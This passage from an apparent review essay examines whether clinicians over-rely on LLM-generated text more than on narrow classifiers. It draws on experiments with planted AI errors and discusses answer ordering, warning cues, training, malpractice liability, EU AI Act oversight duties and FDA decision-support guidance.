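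The three-diagnosis format further limited how much wrong advice could lower physicians' scores, because a wrong suggestion in second or third place does not affect the score for the first. With AI, physicians put the correct diagnosis first in about 33% of cases and somewhere in their three answers in about 60%, so they seem to have often added the classifier's suggestion below their own first choice.

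The physicians also failed to use much of the classifier's correct advice. It was right about 79% of the time, so always ranking its diagnosis first would have more than doubled their final score. People who are reluctant to adopt predictions in general will adopt fewer wrong ones, even if they cannot tell which are wrong. Such reluctance could therefore explain the physicians' apparent resilience just as well as skill at detecting errors.

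The effect of LLM text on physicians remains uncertain. Compared with the prediction alone, LLM text reduced their gain from correct predictions by 10 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 22.1-point reduction to a 2.1-point increase. For wrong predictions, the interval ran from 9.3 points worse with text to 14.9 points better, a range that includes most of the possible loss.

The LLM text may have helped physicians judge when to trust their own answers. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with LLM text and 0.08 without AI. Doctors who can tell when they are likely to be wrong can ask a colleague, which might matter more in a clinic than a few points of accuracy on photographs.

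To separate expertise from the difficulty of the task, the researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They called participants "deferential" if they were never right when the AI was wrong. This pattern was 6.7 percentage points more common among students than physicians (95% CI 0.4 to 13.0). But a participant who ignored the AI completely could also fit the definition. If the AI was wrong on two images, and the participant had an 11.5% chance of being right on each, she would miss both 78% of the time. The measure therefore counts lack of knowledge as deference, and students presumably knew less dermatology than physicians.

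There is also some doubt about who took part. The researchers recruited partly through online platforms, and their tables list physicians as under 18, so at least one participant probably gave a false age or profession.

### When the text comes first

The other half of the participants saw the AI's answer from the start, then reconsidered each case with the answer hidden. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, Xu says that LLM explanations made physicians particularly deferential when the explanations came first.

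The share of physicians classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when LLM text came first than when the physicians answered first. With around 19 physicians in each condition, that is three or four people. After adjustment, the difference was 12.1 points (95% confidence interval −4.4 to 28.6). When physicians saw the prediction alone, the order made almost no difference.

This is the only sign in the physicians' results that generated text might increase deference more than a bare prediction does. The effect is plausible because a physician who has not yet formed an opinion may adopt the one in the text. But the evidence is weak, and the order had no detectable effect on final accuracy in either group. The preprint's abstract reports worse outcomes when the AI came first and was wrong, but its tables compare accuracy by order only across all images.

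### An explanation written to order

GPT-4V's only role in this experiment was to explain the classifier's diagnoses. It received each label, right or wrong, with instructions to explain the diagnosis briefly, list only reasons it was certain of and add nothing else. The prompt therefore did not call for any mention of other diseases or doubts about the label. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have produced a more confident tone.

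The experiment tests what happens when a narrow model's prediction comes with generated prose, so it cannot show whether doctors defer more to an LLM than to a classifier. An LLM asked for its own diagnosis might have expressed doubt or offered alternatives, and it would have made different mistakes.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) tested advice that came from an LLM but consisted mainly of a number. Twenty radiology residents read 15 written breast-imaging cases that ChatGPT-4 Turbo had invented and two radiologists had checked. Each case included a short interpretation and a percentage labelled as the AI's estimate of cancer risk. In half of the readings, the estimate was deliberately wrong, differing from the correct version's by 33 to 80 percentage points.

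| | Correct estimate | Wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| **Early-stage residents, right management** | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| **Advanced residents, right management** | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| **Early-stage residents, right BI-RADS group** | 57.3% | 38.7% |
| **Advanced residents, right BI-RADS group** | 88.0% | 85.3% |

For cancers, a falsely low estimate cut the rate of correct management from 92% to 48% among early-stage residents, who were in their first three years of training. Among advanced residents, who were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a breast-imaging rotation, the rate was 88% with correct estimates and 96% with wrong ones, a difference of only two readings out of 25.

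In 19.4% of the readings where residents chose the right BI-RADS group despite a wrong estimate, they still chose management that followed the estimate. Interpretive bias is an unlikely explanation for these errors, because the residents had interpreted the findings correctly and erred in choosing management.

The residents also had some idea that the wrong estimates were unreliable. Early-stage residents gave correct estimates a median confidence rating of 4 out of 5 and wrong ones a 3, while advanced residents' median ratings were 5 and 1. The early-stage residents' doubts were evidently too weak to keep them from relying on the wrong estimates.

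These results show that advice presented mainly as a number can badly mislead junior doctors, even without persuasive prose. They cannot show that the advice's generative origin mattered, because the screen called the estimates "AI" and the researchers chose the incorrect values themselves, so a classifier's output could have looked identical. The study also had no group without AI and only ten residents at each level of training.

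### Separate experiments side by side

No experiment described so far randomly assigned clinicians to an LLM's own advice or a classifier's on the same cases. The remaining comparison is between experiments that differ in much more than the model:

| Experiment | What readers saw | Readers | Share of advice that was wrong | Could readers leave it unread? | Comparison | Effect of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
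| **Dratsch and colleagues** | A BI-RADS category | 27 radiologists | 24% | No | Right advice | Accuracy 37 to 60 points lower |
| **Jabbour and colleagues** | A model's predictions | 457 hospital clinicians | Half came from a biased model | No | No AI | Accuracy 11.3 points lower |
| **Xu and colleagues, lay people** | A prediction, alone or with LLM text | 623 across all formats | 17% | No | Own first answer | Accuracy 14.6 points lower alone, 21.1 with text |
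| **Xu and colleagues, physicians** | A prediction, alone or with LLM text | 153 across all formats | About 20% | No | Own first answer | Accuracy changed by about 2 points at most |
| ***The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*** | A percentage and short interpretation | 20 radiology residents | 50% | No | Right advice | Correct management 32.0 points lower (early-stage), 1.3 lower (advanced) |
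| **Qazi and colleagues** | Written LLM recommendations | 44 physicians | 50% in one group | Yes | Group without planted errors | Average score 14.0 points lower |
| **Cusacovich and colleagues** | An LLM's list with brief reasons | 13 family doctors | 36% | No | Same advice, hidden | Wrong diagnosis matched about 17 points more often |
| **Chanda and colleagues** | An LLM's answer with sources | 46 physicians | 12.5% | No | Own first answer | 35% of right answers abandoned |
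| **Cheng and colleagues** | An LLM's written analysis | 162 people reporting medical training or experience | Varied by LLM | No | Own first answer | 10% of right answers abandoned |

The largest effect in the table is for a category attributed to a classifier, and one of the smallest is for written analyses from LLMs. But the figures in the last column don't all measure the same thing. Dratsch's figure, unlike Jabbour's, includes the lost benefit of correct advice.

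Clinicians in Jabbour's study gained 2.9 points from the standard model and lost 11.3 with the biased one. Adding these figures gives a gap of about 14 points between better and worse advice, which can be compared with Dratsch's gap of 37 to 60 points in mammography. The gaps differ by at least 23 points, even though both experiments used narrow predictions rather than an LLM.

The same conversion can also mislead. For the lay people in Xu's experiment, the gap in accuracy between right and wrong predictions was about 23 points with the prediction alone and 35 with LLM text. For the physicians, the adjusted figures were about 35 and 22. On this scale, physicians look as easily swayed as lay people, although wrong predictions barely changed their accuracy from its unaided level. Nearly all of their gap came from improved accuracy when the classifier was right.

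Even experiments on the same kind of task can give very different impressions. The paper on LLM-generated risk estimates describes another experiment in which ten residents read mammograms alone and then with AI. They changed their BI-RADS category in 9.7% of readings. That is much smaller than Dratsch's 60-point gap, but it covers all readings and counts good and bad changes together, so the readers in both experiments could have been equally compliant.

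### Counting only the wrong answers that doctors read

Qazi's 14-point difference is also hard to compare with the mammography figures because it includes sound cases and physicians who never consulted ChatGPT. A simple formula corrects for both:

Loss per wrong answer read = average loss ÷ (share of cases with errors × share of wrong answers read)

Adjusting ChatGPT's figure for exposure gives 14 ÷ (0.5 × 0.7), or 40 points, which is within the range of 37 to 60 for mammography. This adjustment removes most of the difference between the published figures, in which the mammography advice appears up to four times as harmful as ChatGPT's.

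The calculation assumes no loss on sound cases or among physicians who never consulted ChatGPT. It also assumes that those who did consult it read all three flawed recommendations. Physicians who use ChatGPT may be less confident than the rest, so the 40 points may not apply to those who chose not to look. This difference does not undermine the estimate for physicians who do use it, because randomisation should have put similar numbers of them in both groups.

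The wider spread of scores in the group with planted errors is a partial check. If 35% of answers lost 40 points and the rest lost nothing, the standard deviation would rise from 19.7 to about 27 points, fairly close to the observed 30.5. But the spread cannot show that the answers with large losses were the ones for which physicians had read an error.

The estimate changes considerably with the inputs:

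| What changes | Loss per wrong answer read |
|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 40 points |
| **The ends of the 95% confidence interval (8.3 and 19.7) replace the 14-point average** | 24 to 56 points |
| **The unadjusted difference of 11.6 points replaces the adjusted one** | 33 points |
| **The leading-diagnosis score replaces the full reasoning score** | 52 points |
| **Sound cases also lost 4 points, because physicians who spotted an error stopped trusting good advice** | 34 points |
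| **Physicians who used ChatGPT read only three-quarters of the flawed recommendations** | 53 points |
| **Every physician read every recommendation** | 28 points |

Most of these values overlap the mammography range, but that doesn't show that the two effects are equal. Qazi's graders awarded partial credit for reasoning, whereas Dratsch's radiologists had to choose the exact category. Both experiments used planted errors, and nobody has shown that the errors were equally hard to notice.

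The reverse calculation can be done for Dratsch's study, in which radiologists received wrong suggestions for 12 of 50 mammograms. A loss of 37 to 60 points on those 12 is equivalent to 9 to 14 points averaged over all 50. If the study had reported only that average, its results would have looked no more alarming than Qazi's.

The average harm can also change when the text stays the same. For example, if a hospital starts automatically displaying ChatGPT's recommendation in every patient's record, more doctors will read its errors, and the average harm could rise.

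### Could reviews have missed a direct comparison?

Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026 for studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, measured their reliance on it, or tested deployed models. None of the nine main studies that the review appraises directly compares LLMs with classifiers, though such a comparison could have met the criteria if it measured reliance.

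This is only weak evidence that no such study exists. Sánchez selected the studies alone, did not aim to be exhaustive and excluded preprints as primary evidence. *Nature Medicine* published Xu's experiment on 4 August, about two weeks before Sánchez updated the search, yet it is not among the nine studies, so he could also have missed a direct comparison.

Other reviews address different questions. Goddard and colleagues completed theirs long before doctors used LLMs. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* counts the studies that found over-reliance, but such a count cannot show how strongly each kind of output misled its readers. Differences in error rates or study design could also be mistaken for differences between models unless a review recorded those details.

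Sánchez found better performance with AI in detection tasks, such as reading mammograms, but not in open-ended diagnostic reasoning. Researchers have mostly tested narrow models on detection and LLMs on diagnostic reasoning. A difference between the two bodies of research might therefore come from the task rather than the type of AI, and a larger search would not solve this problem.

### More, less or no consistent difference

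The evidence that generative output causes more over-reliance comes mainly from lay people, who followed the same classifier more closely when an LLM explained its predictions. The effect of showing text first suggests that physicians might do the same. Doctors in Umerenkov's study also accepted more diagnoses when GPT-3.5 had written reasons for them, but the experiment could not show whether the extra agreement was a mistake.

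On the other hand, the physicians in Xu's experiment gained less from correct predictions when LLM text accompanied them, which suggests that the text did not simply make them more compliant. Cheng's participants kept about 90% of their correct answers after reading an incorrect LLM analysis. Doctors also have more opportunities to avoid an LLM's mistakes, because they can leave a chatbot closed or find a false statement in its answer. But leaving the chatbot closed does not show how well a doctor would resist an error she had read.

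The evidence best fits no consistent difference in how much clinicians over-rely on generative and narrow models. Performance losses with narrow predictions range from modest to severe, and the results for LLMs overlap that range. Clinicians' experience and the way the output is presented seem to matter at least as much as the type of model. For example, radiologists in Spitzer's study followed the same LLM's wrong diagnoses at least twice as often when it gave five ranked options as when it gave a plain answer, although its errors differed somewhat between the formats.

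The two types may still differ in safety. These experiments are so small and varied that they could easily miss a real difference of ten or fifteen points. Xu's study cannot settle the question either, because its physicians had so few correct answers that could become wrong.

A better test would use cases that most clinicians can solve alone. Radiologists could first judge Mrs Lind's nodule unaided, then receive the same wrong estimate of 82%, either as a bare number or within a paragraph of reasons. Half of each group would be told that the estimate came from a classifier, and the other half that it came from an LLM. This would separate the effect of the format from that of the model's reputation. A second experiment would need to use each model's real errors, because an LLM's mistakes may be more or less believable than a classifier's.

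The number of clinicians such a test needs would depend largely on the choice of cases. Suppose clinicians abandon 33% of their right answers when a wrong prediction appears as a bare number and 45% when it appears as a paragraph. Detecting that difference with the usual 80% power takes about 255 initially right answers in each format, even if every decision is independent. If each clinician sees 2.5 wrong predictions and solves 70% of those cases alone, the test needs about 146 clinicians per format. If they solve only 11.5% alone, the accuracy of Xu's physicians, it needs nearly 900 per format.

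## What reduces over-reliance, and what pushes clinicians to defer

Hospitals can try to reduce over-reliance without knowing whether predictive scores or generated text cause more of it. They can change when clinicians see the AI's advice, attach a warning to it, or train them to check it. A remedy should add more rejections of wrong advice than of correct advice. The law sometimes makes it legally safer for clinicians to agree with the AI.

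### Answering before or after the AI

If a doctor makes a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice, the advice cannot anchor that diagnosis, and she can compare the two. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the order matters. Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to collaborate on diagnosis.

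Twenty-seven physicians pasted each case into GPT-4 and read its five most likely diagnoses and seven suggested next steps before giving their own. The other 43 first answered using ordinary reference sources, then gave GPT-4 the case and their answers. GPT-4 returned its own analysis and a table that compared it with the physician's answers and criticised each diagnosis. The physicians then kept or revised their answers.

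| | Average score | Gain over no AI (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI (first answers of the AI-second group)** | 75% | Reference |
| **AI second** | 82% | 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) |
| **AI first** | 85% | 9.9 points (4.7 to 15) |

The difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% CI 1.1 to 16). Answering first did not improve decisions on balance and may have made them worse.

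Greater deference could explain this result, because GPT-4 alone scored 87%, well above the unaided physicians. For example, if the scores are treated as shares of cases answered correctly, a doctor and GPT-4 might both be right in 66 of 100 cases, with only GPT-4 right in 21, only the doctor right in nine, and neither right in four. The doctor might adopt GPT-4's answer in 60% of disagreements when she answers first and in 80% when she reads its answer first.

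| | AI second | AI first |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong answers corrected (of 21)** | 12.6 | 16.8 |
| **Right answers abandoned (of 9)** | 5.4 | 7.2 |
| **Right at the end (of 100)** | 82.2 | 84.6 |

These invented rates come close to the trial's averages, although the doctor who reads the AI's answer first abandons a third more right answers than the one who answers first, and is no better at telling good advice from bad. If the doctor were more accurate than GPT-4, with 21 cases that only she got right and nine that only GPT-4 got right, the same rates would give her 79.8 right answers if she answered first and 77.4 if she read the AI's answer first.

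The trial cannot show which order produced more over-reliance, because the researchers did not plant errors or compare the physicians' responses to right and wrong advice. In the AI-second group, scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the physicians read GPT-4's analysis and fell in 12, about 8% of the total. The same count is impossible for the AI-first group, which gave no unaided answers. Some of the 52 improvements may have come from looking at the case again, which the trial cannot rule out because no group reconsidered its answers without AI.

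Having physicians answer first also biased GPT-4, which anchored on their diagnoses even though the researchers had told it to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, GPT-4's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them, compared with 3% when it answered first. The software could prevent this by recording the physician's answer where the LLM cannot read it.

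A radiologist's opinion cannot influence a nodule classifier's output, so her hospital can hide the score until she has recorded an impression, though hiding an urgent alert would delay it and make it less useful. This approach suits drafting tools least, because a doctor who has already written her own note doesn't need a draft. A radiologist could still examine the scan before opening a drafted report. In the dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues, physicians seemed to defer more when the LLM text came first, but the evidence was weak.

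### Changing how doctors consult an LLM

Software designers can also change how doctors ask questions. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) asked 12 clinicians to think aloud as they worked through complex written cases. With an ordinary chatbot, the clinicians mostly looked up facts. They scanned the answer for one detail that confirmed their view, then moved on.

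Clinicians engaged more deeply when the LLM acted as a specialist who needed a formal clinical note. Visual displays of the AI's reasoning made its steps easier to compare and criticise. A referral note might also help because a GP who has to write out a patient's history is more likely to remember a scan from three years ago. But the researchers studied what clinicians did and preferred, and did not measure how many wrong answers they accepted. Closer engagement with an LLM could make a doctor more critical of its argument or more persuaded by it.

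### Warnings from other models

A doctor who is warned only that AI makes mistakes still doesn't know which answers to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial, by the team behind Qazi's trial, that combined a general warning with a specific one. All 72 physicians could read ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases, with errors planted in three. The general warning was a cue that gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to set realistic expectations. The specific warning was a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light, which the researchers calculated by averaging the assessments of three LLMs from different model families.

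Physicians who received both cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it was about 15 points on each. But a green light may have encouraged physicians to use sound advice they would otherwise have ignored, which would raise scores without reducing over-reliance.

The benchmark figure probably contributed less than the traffic light. It was the same for every case, so it could change physicians' overall trust but not point them to the three flawed recommendations. The trial can't confirm this because no physician received one cue without the other. It also had no group that received only sound advice, so it is unclear how much of the harm from the errors remained with the cues. The gain from the cues was about half the 14-point loss in Qazi's trial, but physicians in that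 trial used an older version of ChatGPT.

The traffic light fails when the other LLMs share ChatGPT's mistake. Suppose 100 of ChatGPT's recommendations are wrong. If the other LLMs make different mistakes from ChatGPT, they might give a green light to ten of the 100. If they share half of its mistakes, they would give a green light to all 50 of those and, at the same 10% rate, to five of the others, for a total of 55.

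| | Checkers make different mistakes | Checkers share half of the mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Right recommendations with a green light** | 810 | 810 |
| **Wrong recommendations with a green light** | 10 | 55 |
| **Chance that a green recommendation is wrong** | 1.2% | 6.4% |

Without a light, the chance of an error is 10%, so the light is informative in both columns. But in the second column, more than half of ChatGPT's errors get a green light. A doctor who treats the three models as independent reviewers will check those errors less carefully than she would have without a warning system. She is double-counting evidence, like the radiologist who counted an irregular edge twice.

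Averaging more models does not remove an error that they all share. LLMs from different companies are trained on much of the same medical literature, so an outdated guideline could cause the same error in all of them. Averaging can also hide useful differences between models. If two models rate a recommendation at 95 and 90 and a third rates it at 25, the mean is 70, which might show as a green or an amber light depending on the cut-off. Showing the doctor that one rating was much lower would give her a better reason to look again.

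Testing this system with planted errors probably makes it look more effective than it is. The researchers put the mistakes into ChatGPT's recommendations, so there was no particular reason for other LLMs to share them. Other LLMs are more likely to share the mistakes that ChatGPT makes by itself, as when GPT-4 approved GPT-3.5's dangerous plan for treating meningitis. A further trial should use natural errors and report how often the light was green for right advice and, separately, for wrong advice.

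A benchmark cue would suit a classifier as well as an LLM, provided the benchmark figure came from patients like the doctor's own. A traffic light for a classifier would need other models that can do the same task, and they might share its errors if they had trained on the same collections of scans. One light is too coarse for a drafted note because it would not identify which sentence was false. It could also be green for a note that omitted Mrs Lind's old scan if the checking models were given only the note. Some clinicians may also resist number ratings, since the clinicians in Rahdari and colleagues' study disliked probabilistic language.

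### What training can take credit for

HealthDay's *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (2026) reports that, in a survey of 1,007 US clinicians, 89% had used AI for work in the past year but only 20% had received any formal training in it. The physicians in the two trials with planted errors were unusually well trained. The nudge trial required at least ten hours of instruction on LLMs, including hands-on practice, according to its registry entry. Qazi's participants had completed 20 hours, but the errors still lowered their scores. Neither trial included untrained physicians, so training may have prevented larger losses or made no difference.

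To measure the effect of training, researchers would need to assign doctors at random to take a course or wait for it, then give half of each group sound advice and half flawed advice:

Protection from training = loss from flawed advice without training − loss from flawed advice with training

This comparison needs many more doctors than Qazi's 44, because it measures the difference between two uncertain losses. If scores varied as much as in that trial, researchers would need about 240 doctors for an 80% chance of detecting a seven-point reduction in the loss. They should also check that trained doctors still accept sound advice, because a course made up of AI failures might teach them to ignore the AI even when it is right.

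Differences in participants' experience with LLMs also make older trials harder to compare. Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring system as Goh's 2024 trial, in which access to GPT-4 barely helped physicians. They attribute their better results to their collaborative design, but only about 8% of their participants had never used generative AI, compared with 32% of Goh's. Their trial had no group using ordinary ChatGPT, so they cannot separate the benefit of the design from that of participants' experience.

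A course for classifier users could teach what a positive result means in their own hospital, where a flag might raise the chance of a clot to only 41%. A course for LLM users could teach them to find the claim a recommendation depends on and check it first, even if that requires a phone call. Both exercises are sensible, but neither trial tested them separately.

### The legal risk of overriding a flag

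Garris (2025), in *Fault Lines*, describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues on how jurors might judge a radiologist who overrides a correct AI flag. More than 1,300 members of the public read about radiologists whose patients were harmed after a missed brain bleed or chest abnormality. The researchers varied what participants learned about AI, then asked whether the radiologist was liable.

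| Brain-bleed case | Participants who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| **No mention of AI** | 56% |
| **AI also missed the bleed** | 50% |
| **AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong** | About 33% |
| **AI found the bleed** | 73% |

Participants were much harsher on a radiologist who disagreed with a correct AI than on one who agreed with a wrong AI, even though the patient suffered the same harm in every version. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, an Axios article (Bettelheim, 2026), reports that in the chest case, a missed lung cancer, 78.7% sided against a radiologist who had disagreed with the AI.

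Suppose a radiologist is 95% sure that a flag is false. If she overrides 100 such flags, five patients have an undetected bleed, and those who sue have strong evidence against her. If she instead orders another scan for every patient, 95 of the scans are unnecessary, but the patients who had them are unlikely to sue. She avoids most of the legal risk, while patients and insurers pay for the scans. In Bettelheim's article, Bernstein calls this possibility "defensive medicine."

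This pressure can cause over-reliance without automation bias. The radiologist may check the scan carefully, conclude that the AI is wrong and follow it anyway. Training her to spot errors would not help in that case, because she has already spotted the error. The pressure discourages her from dismissing the AI's flags, but it gives her little reason to ignore a bleed that the AI missed.

Telling jurors about an AI's error rate reduces the pressure on radiologists to defer. It made participants more lenient towards radiologists who had disagreed with the AI and towards those who had missed the same bleed as the AI. Disclosure therefore lowers the legal risk for both groups, but it may not make overriding a flag as safe as following it.

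In a 2026 *Nature Health* study with 282 mock jurors, Bernstein and colleagues later tested whether the radiologist's procedure affects jurors' judgments. In the case they judged, an AI correctly flagged a scan and the radiologist overrode it. About 75% of jurors found that she had failed in her duty of care when she read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when she read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes jurors as "almost 50% more likely" to side against her after a single reading, but these percentages imply about 42%. If the researchers divided the jurors evenly, the 95% confidence interval for the 22-point difference would be roughly 11 to 33 points.

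The researchers suggest that two readings could also reduce anchoring and automation bias, though they would take more time, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* They also think jurors may have taken the single reading for passive deference to the machine. That explanation is odd, since the radiologist had overridden the machine. Jurors may have just thought that two readings were more careful than one. A study could distinguish between these explanations by including a radiologist who reads the scan twice after the flag.

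Mock jurors do not hear days of expert testimony, and AJMC (2026) cautions that more research is needed to establish how well their views predict real verdicts. Both experiments also involved flags on images. An LLM that lists cancer fourth among five possibilities has not flagged it as clearly, so a doctor who dismisses the suggestion might face less blame. But a saved chat could show a jury a full page of reasons that the doctor rejected.

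### Liability for following wrong advice

Doctors can also face claims for following a faulty system's advice. In Arab48's *بريطانيا* (2026), Britain's Medical Protection Society, which represents doctors accused of malpractice, gives the example of software that wrongly recommends a higher dose of the blood thinner warfarin and causes severe bleeding. The society says UK law allows courts to hold the doctor fully liable, even if the error came from the AI. It wants the law to treat AI systems as products, so that developers share the liability.

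The threat of such claims could encourage doctors to check advice before following it. Whether it outweighs the pressure to agree probably depends on the decision. A doctor who acts on a false cancer flag usually orders another test, which might reveal the mistake, but following a wrong dose recommendation can injure the patient directly.

Contracts can leave doctors with more of the risk. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, describes an Alabama wrongful-death case over a heart-screening tool. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians when AI products injure patients despite proper use. It argues that vendors, and hospitals that require a tool, should be responsible instead.

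The effect of such a shield on reliance would depend on its wording. If it protected doctors who followed wrong advice but not those who overrode right advice, agreeing with the AI would become even safer for them. If it covered any reasonable decision for which the doctor had recorded her reasons, she would be freer to disagree. The association also wants vendors to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. This would help doctors judge the advice, and Bernstein's evidence suggests it would also help jurors evaluate doctors' decisions.

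### The EU's duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions automation bias by name. It requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing their use can remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output and can disregard or override it.

These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the deadline for AI in regulated products such as medical devices moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists human oversight among the postponed duties.

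A nodule classifier sold as a medical device will normally fall under the 2028 date, as will an LLM product sold for diagnosis if it counts as a device that needs outside assessment. A general-purpose LLM is not high-risk merely because a doctor can ask it about a patient. If she opens an ordinary chatbot on her phone, Article 14 does not directly require its maker to protect her from automation bias.

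Knowing that a system can fail may also be a weak safeguard, since Skitka's students knew their monitor could fail and still followed its errors. Besides warning users, a company could have clinicians make an initial reading without AI, or test how often they catch the system's mistakes.

### The FDA's test of independent review

In the United States, some decision-support software escapes regulation as a medical device if it meets four legal criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the Food and Drug Administration interprets them. The current version, dated 29 January, replaced one issued on 6 January, and is non-binding. To qualify, software must:

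- not analyse medical images or certain signals, such as a heart tracing
- work from medical information, such as symptoms, reports or guidelines
- support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing her judgement
- let her independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she need not rely primarily on it

The nodule classifier fails the first criterion because it analyses a scan, so it is a device however well its output is explained. A risk score based on other information might qualify, such as the guidance's example of software that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. This software does not strictly meet the third criterion because it gives a single output, but the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate. The agency would still regulate the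 software if it predicted a heart problem within the next 24 hours.

The FDA judges generative AI by the same questions as other software, according to Wireless Life Sciences' *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026). This can lead it to treat identical text differently depending on what the LLM was given. A product that turns a radiologist's own findings into a summary with a recommended diagnosis may avoid enforcement, but one that produces the findings from the scan is a device.

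Time pressure can also push clinicians to defer. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* says the guidance warns of automation bias especially in urgent decisions, and the National Law Review reports that the FDA now considers urgency and the level of automation when assessing whether a doctor can review a recommendation. That concern has some support, since the pathologists gave the AI more weight under a countdown.

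For the review, the agency recommends that developers describe in plain language the software's intended patients, required inputs, development, test results and known limitations, according to a summary by CITI Program, a training provider. The output should also flag missing or unusual inputs. A narrow risk score can meet these recommendations fairly easily because it has one task and a fixed set of inputs. The maker of a general-purpose LLM would struggle to list every input, and test results on one kind of question are weak evidence of how the model performs on another. The guidance also denies lenient treatment to a product that bases a specific diagnosis on information nobody can trace to well-accepted sources.

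Even if an LLM's citations appear to meet the fourth criterion by letting a doctor review the basis for a recommendation, the doctor may review it and still be misled, as Chanda's physicians often were when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer. The agency could ask companies to run a stricter test by showing clinicians right and wrong recommendations with the proposed explanations and reporting how many of each the clinicians accept.

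Bettelheim reports that the FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the agency to keep its current approach to generative devices, while hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how their systems perform. A new framework would not necessarily cover a general chatbot that a doctor consults on her own initiative, because the FDA oversees only software that meets the legal definition of a device.
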